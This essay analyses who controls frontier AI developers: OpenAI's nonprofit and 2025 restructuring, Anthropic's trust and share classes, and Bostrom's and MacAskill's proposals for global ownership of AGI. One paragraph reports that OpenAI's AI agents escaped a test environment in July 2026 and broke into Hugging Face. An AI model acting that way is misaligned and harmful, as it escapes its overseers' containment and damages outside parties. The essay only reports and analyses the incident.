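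The directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its mission, and usually only another director or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting it. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But people outside Delaware can't vote for her, and the beneficiaries can't tell her what to do. The nonprofit's board can change OpenAI's structure unless the attorneys general stop it.

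Public benefit status is weaker, since only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Some scholars cited in the Harvard chapter think it adds almost nothing to the freedom ordinary directors already have. The board can turn the company back into an ordinary corporation with a majority of the shareholders' votes, unless the company's charter makes this harder.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It said that this status legally allowed directors to weigh the public interest but gave them no reason to, because only shareholders could elect, remove or sue them. Under the new design, five trustees with no financial stake in the company would hold special Class T shares, which carry very little claim on profits but let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

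The trustees would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, a majority. According to the Harvard chapter, they would get the third seat in May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company appeared to have passed that sum by the first half of 2024. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure, for example, that its leaders had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It didn't expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business.

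Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the rest of the design, which the three helped to draft as Anthropic's lawyers. The trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, though the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. The company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The Harvard chapter calls this odd, because shareholders who might sue trustees for harming the company would be unlikely to sue them for letting it make money by taking risks with safety.

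The trustees can change the trust with the agreement of the shareholders or, until the trustees control a majority of the board, the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows as the trust gains power. Anthropic said it needed this failsafe because the trust was an experiment.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whose work Gioino (2026) describes in *Harvard Law*, thinks this "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable because trustees who know that investors can remove them won't go too far. But if the trust exists to stop a very profitable and dangerous project, the kill switch is a serious weakness, because that is when investors would most want to use it. Anthropic's stock market listing has since changed who those investors are.

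Fried and Idan Reiter warn that guardians whom investors can't remove may defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

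According to Gioino, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had guardians of this kind, a very small sample. Europe has more experience with a related arrangement, in which a foundation owns or controls a company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Harvard chapter reports that such companies have been fairly profitable, and that separating the foundation's directors from the company's managers seems to help protect the mission.

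### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal authority to do so. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, had no seat on the board. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

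The employees did the most to defeat the board. Nearly all of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino. Many of them had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI paid them partly in equity and they rarely had a chance to sell it. In February 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital completed a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Outside investors had no votes, but they could make the employees' shares worthless. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that during the crisis they were pulling out of such share purchases and considering marking the company's value down to zero.

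Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible by promising a job to everyone at OpenAI. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The board could choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make the researchers stay or keep the computers running without Microsoft.

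The Harvard chapter calls employees and suppliers who own equity "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, when the greater danger came from superstakeholders the companies couldn't operate without. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for listed companies gradually giving up their social aims, partly because they fear a takeover. OpenAI had no public shareholders and no takeover to fear, but it still came under overwhelming pressure. Choosing investors carefully didn't prevent this either, because Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, had invested by buying employees' shares, not by making something like a donation.

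Money may not be the only reason the staff backed Altman. The Harvard chapter describes its account as partly speculative, and many employees may have been loyal to him or angry with a board that had explained so little. Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026. If the board had set out its evidence in 2023, it might have kept the support of more of the staff. But it would still have needed the support of people its legal powers didn't cover.

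Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They believed Altman couldn't be trusted to run OpenAI safely, but he stayed, while they and several leading safety researchers left. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, started her own company. Neither of them gave their new company a guardian structure.

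The Harvard chapter considers ways to change employees' incentives. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety targets and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and the targets would cover about three years, while the worst dangers might take much longer to appear. A company could also borrow money to pay staff in cash, with loans that became more costly if it abandoned its mission. But it would need lenders who cared enough about the mission to accept a low return, and there may be few.

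### The 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, investigated, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a revised version. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' profits, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity.

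The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. According to the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, these shares let the Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation must also approve any change to the mission and any sale of the company. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation.

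The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. But *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026, with Orson Aguilar) points out that the company's articles don't define safety and security decisions. A board that wanted to release a risky model could treat the question as a commercial one.

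Bonta can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which gives him time to object under charity law but no automatic veto.

The attorneys general also have other interests to think about. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta had won. The agreement mentions jobs and tax revenue several times. An official elected by Californians has good reasons to want these things, but wanting them could make him reluctant to be hard on the company.

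The restructuring also changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. OpenAI can now use other suppliers, so Microsoft alone would find it harder to stop OpenAI's work. The restructuring did not reduce the power of employees who own shares.

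In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit did try to do so in November 2023, but the result does little to support the case for nonprofit control.

### The first year under the new structure

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by campaigners who had expected the arrangement to fail. If the company's board makes a mistake, mostly the same people have to correct it. If the European research applies here, this much overlap is a bad sign. The two members who sit only on the Foundation's board are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first five trustees. Christiano joined in September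 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent member. Fried, who says Altman chose the current board, doubts that its members are any more constrained than the directors of 2023 were.

The campaigners also say that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams. This happened over about two years, so the restructuring can't explain all of the closures. They give more weight than Fried does to OpenAI's decision to drop "safely" from its mission statement. He thinks the change matters little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

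The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings make it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held, though it couldn't easily have turned the shares into cash. A safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation over $16 billion. Even if its directors owned no shares themselves, they could reasonably worry about losing money meant for charity. Anthropic's design avoids this problem by giving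 the trust almost no financial stake.

The new structure faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's power to stop releases was of little use because the failure happened during the company's own testing. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California is also investigating. The officials who can enforce the nonprofit's duties are therefore acting, but only after the harm occurred.

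The attorneys general may soon have to decide whether to keep the conditions. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask them to change the agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### A few people deciding for everyone

Even if all these devices worked, a handful of unelected people would still make decisions that affect everyone, and most of those affected couldn't buy a share. This is the main objection to private ownership, and Altman seems to accept part of it. When OpenAI filed for its listing, he wrote that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

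The usual reply is that owners have much less freedom than this suggests. Customers can go elsewhere, investors can refuse to put in more money, and researchers can resign. The company also has to obey the law, including several states' new AI laws. Thierer would add that competitors will expose a badly run company faster than any government office could. This is a good reply as long as several companies have similar systems. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 partly support it, because a small board couldn't impose its will on everyone else. But they also count against nonprofit control, because the board was the part of OpenAI with a duty to humanity.

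Customers, investors and employees would have much less influence over a private company that gained a long lead. Customers who need the best system would have nowhere else to go, and a company with the only AGI might earn enough to stop depending on investors. OpenAI employees' threat to resign worked in 2023 because the company couldn't replace them. If AI could do most of the research, a company could let its employees leave.

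Computing power would probably remain a constraint for longer, because even a very advanced AI needs chips, electricity and buildings. A supplier could still refuse service, unless the company owned its data centres. The host government would also keep its legal powers, though it might act too slowly. Bostrom suggests placing government representatives inside a globally owned AGI company or creating a board to monitor it continuously. Either measure would work equally well for a private company.

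Like a national project with a long lead, the company could pause development to make its systems safe without losing the race. That decision would rest mostly with its directors and chief executive. If they disagreed, the staff might no longer be able to settle the dispute as OpenAI's staff did, and the outcome would depend heavily on who could actually give orders to the AI.

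## A company owned by investors or governments around the world

Supporters of global ownership want to open the AGI company to people whom private owners would exclude, but they disagree about who should hold the shares.

### What "globally owned" can mean

In the simplest version, such as Bostrom's open global investment model, anyone may buy shares. A teacher in Nairobi, a Norwegian state fund and an American billionaire could all own part of the company, each in proportion to what they could afford.

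In another version, governments own the company, and people have a stake only through their governments. The main precedent is Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model to AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

Global ownership could also mean giving every person an equal share, whether or not they could pay. If the company were worth $10 trillion, each person's share would be worth about $1,200. Neither Bostrom nor MacAskill proposes this. MacAskill comes closest, since he would divide 5% of the equity among countries in proportion to population. At the same valuation, that is about $60 a person, and it would go to governments rather than individuals. Bostrom hopes that charities, religious organisations and perhaps even a UN-controlled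 fund would buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. He accepts that a UN-run project could be more inclusive, but thinks that those who now have the power and money would have little reason to agree to it.

The investor-owned and government-owned versions overlap. Bostrom's proposed company would be open to sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for states, and MacAskill's would let companies and individuals buy non-voting shares.

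### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom defines his model by five features:

- Investors in many countries can buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI.
- Governments and companies take steps to reduce the risk of expropriation, which means a government taking the property openly or through taxes and orders with the same effect.
- The companies have stronger internal governance than large companies usually do.
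- The host government sets rules for responsible AI development, or works with the companies in a public-private partnership.
- Countries add further international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

As an example, he describes an imaginary American company called AGI Corp, which trades on a stock exchange and may be a public benefit corporation. It arranges its initial public offering so that many people get shares. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, can also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Ideally, charities and other nonprofits hold a significant stake. The board meets more often than most and has more ways to check what happens inside the company.

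The US government would keep its ordinary powers over AGI Corp. It could ban a product, stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would reinforce these promises with laws, treaties and data centres in several countries.

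He gives three reasons for the design. First, he wants to rely on property law, which courts, investors and officials already know how to use, because he expects it to hold up better under strain than a new institution invented for AGI. Second, he wants to spread ownership, especially among people with power. A senator or a foreign prince with money in AGI Corp would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure, and a rival country could share in the profits and votes instead of only resenting the project. By his calculation, the gains would also be shared more equally worldwide than under a US national project. Third, he thinks the design is feasible because AI companies and their investors would probably accept it, governments wouldn't have to pay for it, and it could start at once.

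Bostrom wants influential people to own shares in AGI Corp so that they will defend it against seizure by the government, but he also relies on the government to regulate it. These shareholders could also protect the company from safety rules, because a senator who would lose money if the government seized it would also lose money if the government halted a profitable model for six months.

In the preamble to a later version of the paper, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo". He thinks supporters could push for a purer form of it, or resist proposals, such as nationalisation, that would move away from it. He also suggests ways for a private company to take in investors from around the world without a normal US listing. A listed fund could own a large part of the company while the company itself stayed private. The company could also list in London, Toronto or Singapore,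 or US regulators could waive some of their rules. Anthropic and SpaceX have since chosen ordinary US listings, so the industry is now closer to his model than when he described it.

Bostrom also considers whether the distribution of shares might not matter, because AGI could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be enough for anyone. He imagines an investor who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, which would provide about ten solar systems for every living person. But he doesn't rely on this argument. Many people care about how much they have compared with others, and a government worried about losing a race will probably find a shareholding more reassuring than a forecast of great wealth. A gift from a rich investor also wouldn't give the recipients a say in how the company develops AGI. Bostrom intends the model for the years before full superintelligence,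 after which he expects that people may have to rethink governance altogether.

### Who would have the votes

AGI Corp has three classes of shares. Every share has an equal claim on profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Bostrom doesn't say how many shares of each class the company would issue. Suppose it issues 1 billion A shares, 50 million B shares and 1 million C shares.

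| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1,000 million | 1 | 1,000 million | 95.1% | 40% |
| **B** | 50 million | 10 | 500 million | 4.8% | 20% |
| **C** | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 0.1% | 40% |

The C holders receive about a thousandth of the profits but have as many votes as all the A holders together. They can win any vote with the support of slightly more than half of the B shares or a quarter of the A shares. Small shareholders often don't vote, and if just over a third of the other votes go unused, the C holders have a majority by themselves.

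Much therefore depends on who may buy each class of shares. Bostrom suggests that anyone in the world could buy A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy B and C shares. The US government could offer C shares to countries that help it keep advanced chips from its rivals, which would make share ownership a tool of foreign policy. Bostrom also suggests giving C shares to "key parties" as founder shares. He says that both votes and profits should ideally be widely distributed, but a company could follow his example exactly and still leave its founders in charge.

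The 20% limit has a similar weakness. Bostrom seems to mean 20% of the shares. A country that used its whole allowance on A shares would have about 8% of the votes, but one that bought every B and C share would control 60% of the votes while owning less than 5% of the company. To limit national influence, the cap would have to apply to votes. Bostrom also mentions the limit only for foreign investors, so Americans could apparently own as much as they liked.

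A golden share goes further, because it lets its holder veto specified decisions however small the holder's stake. Bostrom would regard a government-held golden share as a form of soft nationalisation and a weaker version of his model.

### One company or several

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. In the single-company version, governments would help AGI Corp get far ahead of everyone else. They could give it subsidies and tax breaks, and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. AGI Corp could buy those competitors if the US government agreed not to enforce antitrust law. Congress could also make it illegal to develop AGI without a licence and license only one company.

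The choice between competing companies and a single one depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it's a very useful technology much like earlier ones, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, and investors who can't tell which company will win can buy shares in all of them. If it might escape human control, a single company with a long lead could pause without being overtaken, as could a single national project.

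Only the version with several companies is close to the status quo. To create a single AGI Corp in 2026, the government would have to shut down or merge the AI work of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Their shareholders include millions of people with pension funds. If the government refused these companies a licence, it would destroy much of their shares' value, which is hard to reconcile with a model that promises to protect investors. AGI Corp could avoid this by buying its competitors at a fair price, but the owners would then have to agree on what each company was worth and who would run the combined company.

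### Intelsat

Governments have jointly owned an important commercial technology before. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but the United States led in communications satellites. In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the country to building a worldwide system of them. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, the government expected AT&T to serve mainly the profitable routes between rich countries. The government wanted a system that would also reach developing countries and win the United States influence there.

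In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, as a private company. Six of its directors represented telecommunications companies, six represented the general public, and the president appointed three. COMSAT then became the American member of Intelsat and managed the organization, hiring other companies to develop the satellites.

UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the original voting rules. Each member agreed to pay a percentage of the estimated $200 million cost and received the same percentage of the ownership and votes. The percentages followed forecasts of international telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Japan 2%.

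The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, though a meeting was valid only if members with at least another 8.5% of the votes attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the United States needed allies with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so at first it also needed some European support. If members couldn't agree on certain matters within 60 days, such as a launch or a particular contract, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision.

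Members' shares shrank as more countries joined, but newcomers could hold no more than 17% in total, so the American share could never fall below 83% of its initial 61%, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1%, which is probably a mistake, since 83% of that would be less than half.) Members still made most decisions unanimously.

Other governments accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements, and everyone expected the Europeans to be in a stronger position by then. Abbott Washburn, who took part in those talks for the United States, later told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States".

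The talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the satellites, and COMSAT stopped managing the system in 1979. Under the agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), each member's investment rose or fell with its use of the system. Each country had one vote in an assembly, while seats on the board that managed the system depended on investment.

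Intelsat did what its founders wanted. It reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and had little competition for more than a decade. Then countries and regions launched their own satellites, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over much of its telephone business. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rates, so when competition forced down its prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. The United States had accepted this sort of generosity to win friends during the Cold War, and had less reason to once the war ended. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. It traded on the stock market from 2013 to 2020, and the satellite operator SES now owns it.

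Forethought suggests that the United States might make a similar bargain over AGI, accepting less influence later in exchange for a dominant position at first. This worked for satellites because waiting did the other countries little harm. American officials cared most about a few early decisions, above all which kind of satellite to use, and could give up control without much loss once they had made them. With AGI, the early decisions might settle almost everything. If the country that controlled the first AGI could use it to extend its lead, it would not need to honour a promise to share power ten years later. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the trade if it expects its dominance to grow.

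### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan gives the project nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan out, despite its importance in making chips, so that China would be more likely to join later. He doesn't propose China as a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse.

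The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack the members or train frontier models without permission. These countries would share half of it equally and half in proportion to population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would have votes.

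Like Intelsat, the project would pay private companies to do the technical work. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind might develop the AI under contract, but the project would own it. Members would need permission to train any model outside the project using more than a set amount of computing power. MacAskill wants the project's own training runs to be perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that no competitor could catch up quickly. Countries in good standing could buy access to the AI and trade in its products, while the members would exclude other countries from AI-related trade.

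Voting rules wouldn't help the other members if American soldiers took over the data centres, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. He concedes that the United States might never accept the shared switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

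He calls the proposal a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong and doesn't plan to take the research further. He still tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant since he wrote the proposal, partly because he thinks companies may have enough commercial incentive to make AI safe without one.

### When the United States could decide alone

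Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52%. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Major decisions include the choice of AI company, the values and rules that the AI should follow, when to release a model, and changes to the treaty.

No major decision could pass without the United States, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. Whether the United States could reach two thirds by itself depends on who buys the 23%. Shares bought by companies and individuals have no votes. If they buy the full 23%, countries hold the other 77% of the equity, and the American share of the votes is 52/77, or 67.5%.

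| Who holds the 23% | Equity with votes | American votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries hold all of it** | 100% | 52.0% | No |
| **Countries and companies hold half each** | 88.5% | 58.8% | No |
| **Companies and individuals hold all of it** | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| **The same, and the reserved 10% has no votes** | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States passes two thirds of the votes once 22 of the 23 points carry no votes. This could happen on the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably can't vote. The last row is possible because MacAskill gives countries in good standing part of the profits but doesn't say clearly whether those outside the project would vote.

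In either case, only the rule about founding members would restrain the United States. That rule is fairly strong, because the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders for a major decision, and any four founders could block one. Even the whole Five Eyes group would need one of the four chip-making countries. But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. If governments adopted that text unchanged, the United States could start with the power to amend the treaty by itself.

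Intelsat's founders avoided this problem by requiring a set number of votes beyond those of the largest member. Under that rule, the United States needed votes from at least one other member to pass a decision, however large its own share became. A treaty for AGI could use the same wording.

### Rewards for founders and early investors

The main moral objection to open global investment is that it would make a small group of people very rich for doing something dangerous. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised it in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to encourage another company to develop AGI. By the time he wrote, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. He thinks that founders and early investors in AGI companies have increased the risk of human extinction, and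 that open global investment would legitimise giving them a huge fortune or extra influence over the future. He also criticised the paper for not discussing this.

Bostrom replied that in the rest of the economy, people's profits have little to do with whether they make extinction more or less likely. He thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. Those who believe the founders acted badly can blame them rather than take their money. He says governments could also tax the gains, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on income or capital gains above $1 trillion. A person who gained $1.5 trillion would then pay an additional $50 billion. He would allow much higher rates, but not rates close to 100%, which would amount to confiscation.

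This is a reasonable answer about money, but Dai was also worried about influence. A founder who holds C shares with 1,000 votes each could sell other shares to pay a tax on their gains and keep nearly all their control of the company. Bostrom's example strengthens this part of the objection, since he suggests giving those shares to founders.

Another commenter would accept the model only if existing owners' stakes became much smaller and most of the investment went into safety research. Smaller stakes would reduce the founders' votes as well as their wealth. But a government that forced a company to dilute its owners' shares would be doing something much like expropriation. A company could reduce its founders' votes voluntarily when it sells new shares, though founders have little reason to propose this.

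### Is it only the status quo?

Other commenters thought Bostrom had mostly given a name to what AI companies were already doing. One asked whether the philosophy was simply to let the companies do what they liked. Another said the paper hadn't seriously considered why people might dislike the present arrangement. Executives can use a company for their own purposes, for example by building an AI that favours them over other shareholders, and the profit motive can lead staff to harm the public, as it did in the tobacco industry.

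Bostrom answered that officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. He doubted that research on corruption would settle this, and thought the answer might depend more on how far one trusts the people likely to run an AGI company or a government project. He added that his model lets governments regulate AI companies much more strictly than they do now, restrict harmful ways of making money, and offer prizes for useful ones. Under his model, a dangerous system would need approval from both the company and the government, while under a national project it would need only the government's.

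These replies make Bostrom's model easier to defend but less specific. It allows one company or many, light regulation or a close partnership with the state, and ordinary shares or shares with 1,000 votes. It clearly excludes a government that takes over the company, taxes away nearly all the gains or forces foreigners to sell, but it leaves open how strictly the government should regulate AGI. The model is therefore mostly a case against nationalisation and for letting more people invest.

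### Is a treaty too slow?

Bostrom objects mainly that governments couldn't set up a jointly owned project in time. A treaty could take years to negotiate, and the new organisation would run on rules less tested than ordinary company law. Governments would have to find enormous sums, which some couldn't afford. Spies would also be harder to keep out if the staff came from many countries. He adds that companies could begin under his model at once, and governments could strengthen it with a treaty later.

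Intelsat's history suggests that a treaty needn't take so long. Forethought points out that governments set up Intelsat in only two years, from the American law of August 1962 to the signing of interim agreements in August 1964. They could do this because few countries took part and the Europeans negotiated as a group. They also left the hardest questions for later, and the permanent agreement then took another four years. MacAskill's proposal copies this approach. A small group of countries would found the project under interim rules, and the members would agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

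Two years is fast for a treaty, but it could be a long time in AI. The American government also had more control over satellites in 1964 than it has over AI. It had developed much of the technology itself, and nobody else in the West could launch a satellite. AT&T had built an experimental satellite, but its worldwide system was still a plan, which officials could stop. An Intelsat for AGI would have to take over from companies that already have the researchers, the chips and hundreds of millions of customers. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't operate without, which would give the Netherlands some bargaining power.

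MacAskill accepts that bureaucracy could make the project slower and less competent than its competitors. He also calls his group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the United States wouldn't agree to less than a dominant share, and that a small group of democracies is still better than one country deciding for everyone.

Governments outside the United States may prefer an official partnership between states to buying shares in AGI Corp. Bostrom acknowledges that such a partnership might seem more legitimate than an American corporation. It could also save them money, because the United States would tax AGI Corp's profits before foreign shareholders received their part, but might agree not to tax a project that it owned jointly with other governments.

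The United States would have less to gain, because it already has the leading companies. MacAskill thinks the other founders could offer to share the costs, supply researchers and give the project priority for chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or start an AGI programme of their own. He admits that some of these threats sound far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that superintelligence is close and that the first country to build it could dominate the rest. They would then be most likely to agree to his project, but would also have the least time to set it up.

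## Whether selling shares to the public spreads control

Supporters of open global investment argue that anyone who buys voting shares in an AGI company gets a say in what it does, wherever they live. Critics reply that founders write the voting rules before selling shares, so they can sell rights to the profits while keeping the votes. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a good test because the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, and it had to explain its voting rules in a prospectus, the document published for investors before shares are sold.

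### Anthropic's five classes of shares

When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. All were Class A shares, one of five classes described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from the day before the company set the price.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
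| **A** | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| **F** | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
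| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The single Class F share has a fixed percentage of that vote, so the founders keep their majority however many shares Anthropic sells and however many people buy them. If the Class A shares have 10 billion votes between them, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share goes up to about 15.06 billion votes. Founders of other companies usually hold shares with a fixed number of votes each, so their power shrinks when the company issues more shares.

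Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which included about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed its prospectus in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder could give away even 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

Two of Anthropic's largest owners, Amazon and Google, cannot vote on general matters because their shares are Class N. Amazon has 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic has put about another 5%, also in Class N, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The people who bought shares in the listing got between 6% and 7% of the company. Since about a third of all the shares have no votes, that gave them roughly a tenth of Class A, or about 5% of the general vote.

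If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally convert to Class A shares and gain votes. Those votes would come out of the 49.9%, reducing the voting share of the other Class A holders but not that of the founders.

Business partners may have influence without votes, as Microsoft had at OpenAI in 2023. Alongside the listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven chip and computing companies, five of which already supply it directly or through partners. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but found no sign that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

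### Who decides

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders have enough votes to fill those seats by themselves. Class A holders can vote, but the prospectus warns that they generally can't change the result "regardless of how they vote".

Outside investors had more power over the board while the company was private. Holders of ordinary shares then elected two directors, and investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust already elected four. Razavi was still on the board in October, but under the new rules the founders decide whether she stays. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies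 for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic therefore moved control from investors to founders as it opened its ownership to the public.

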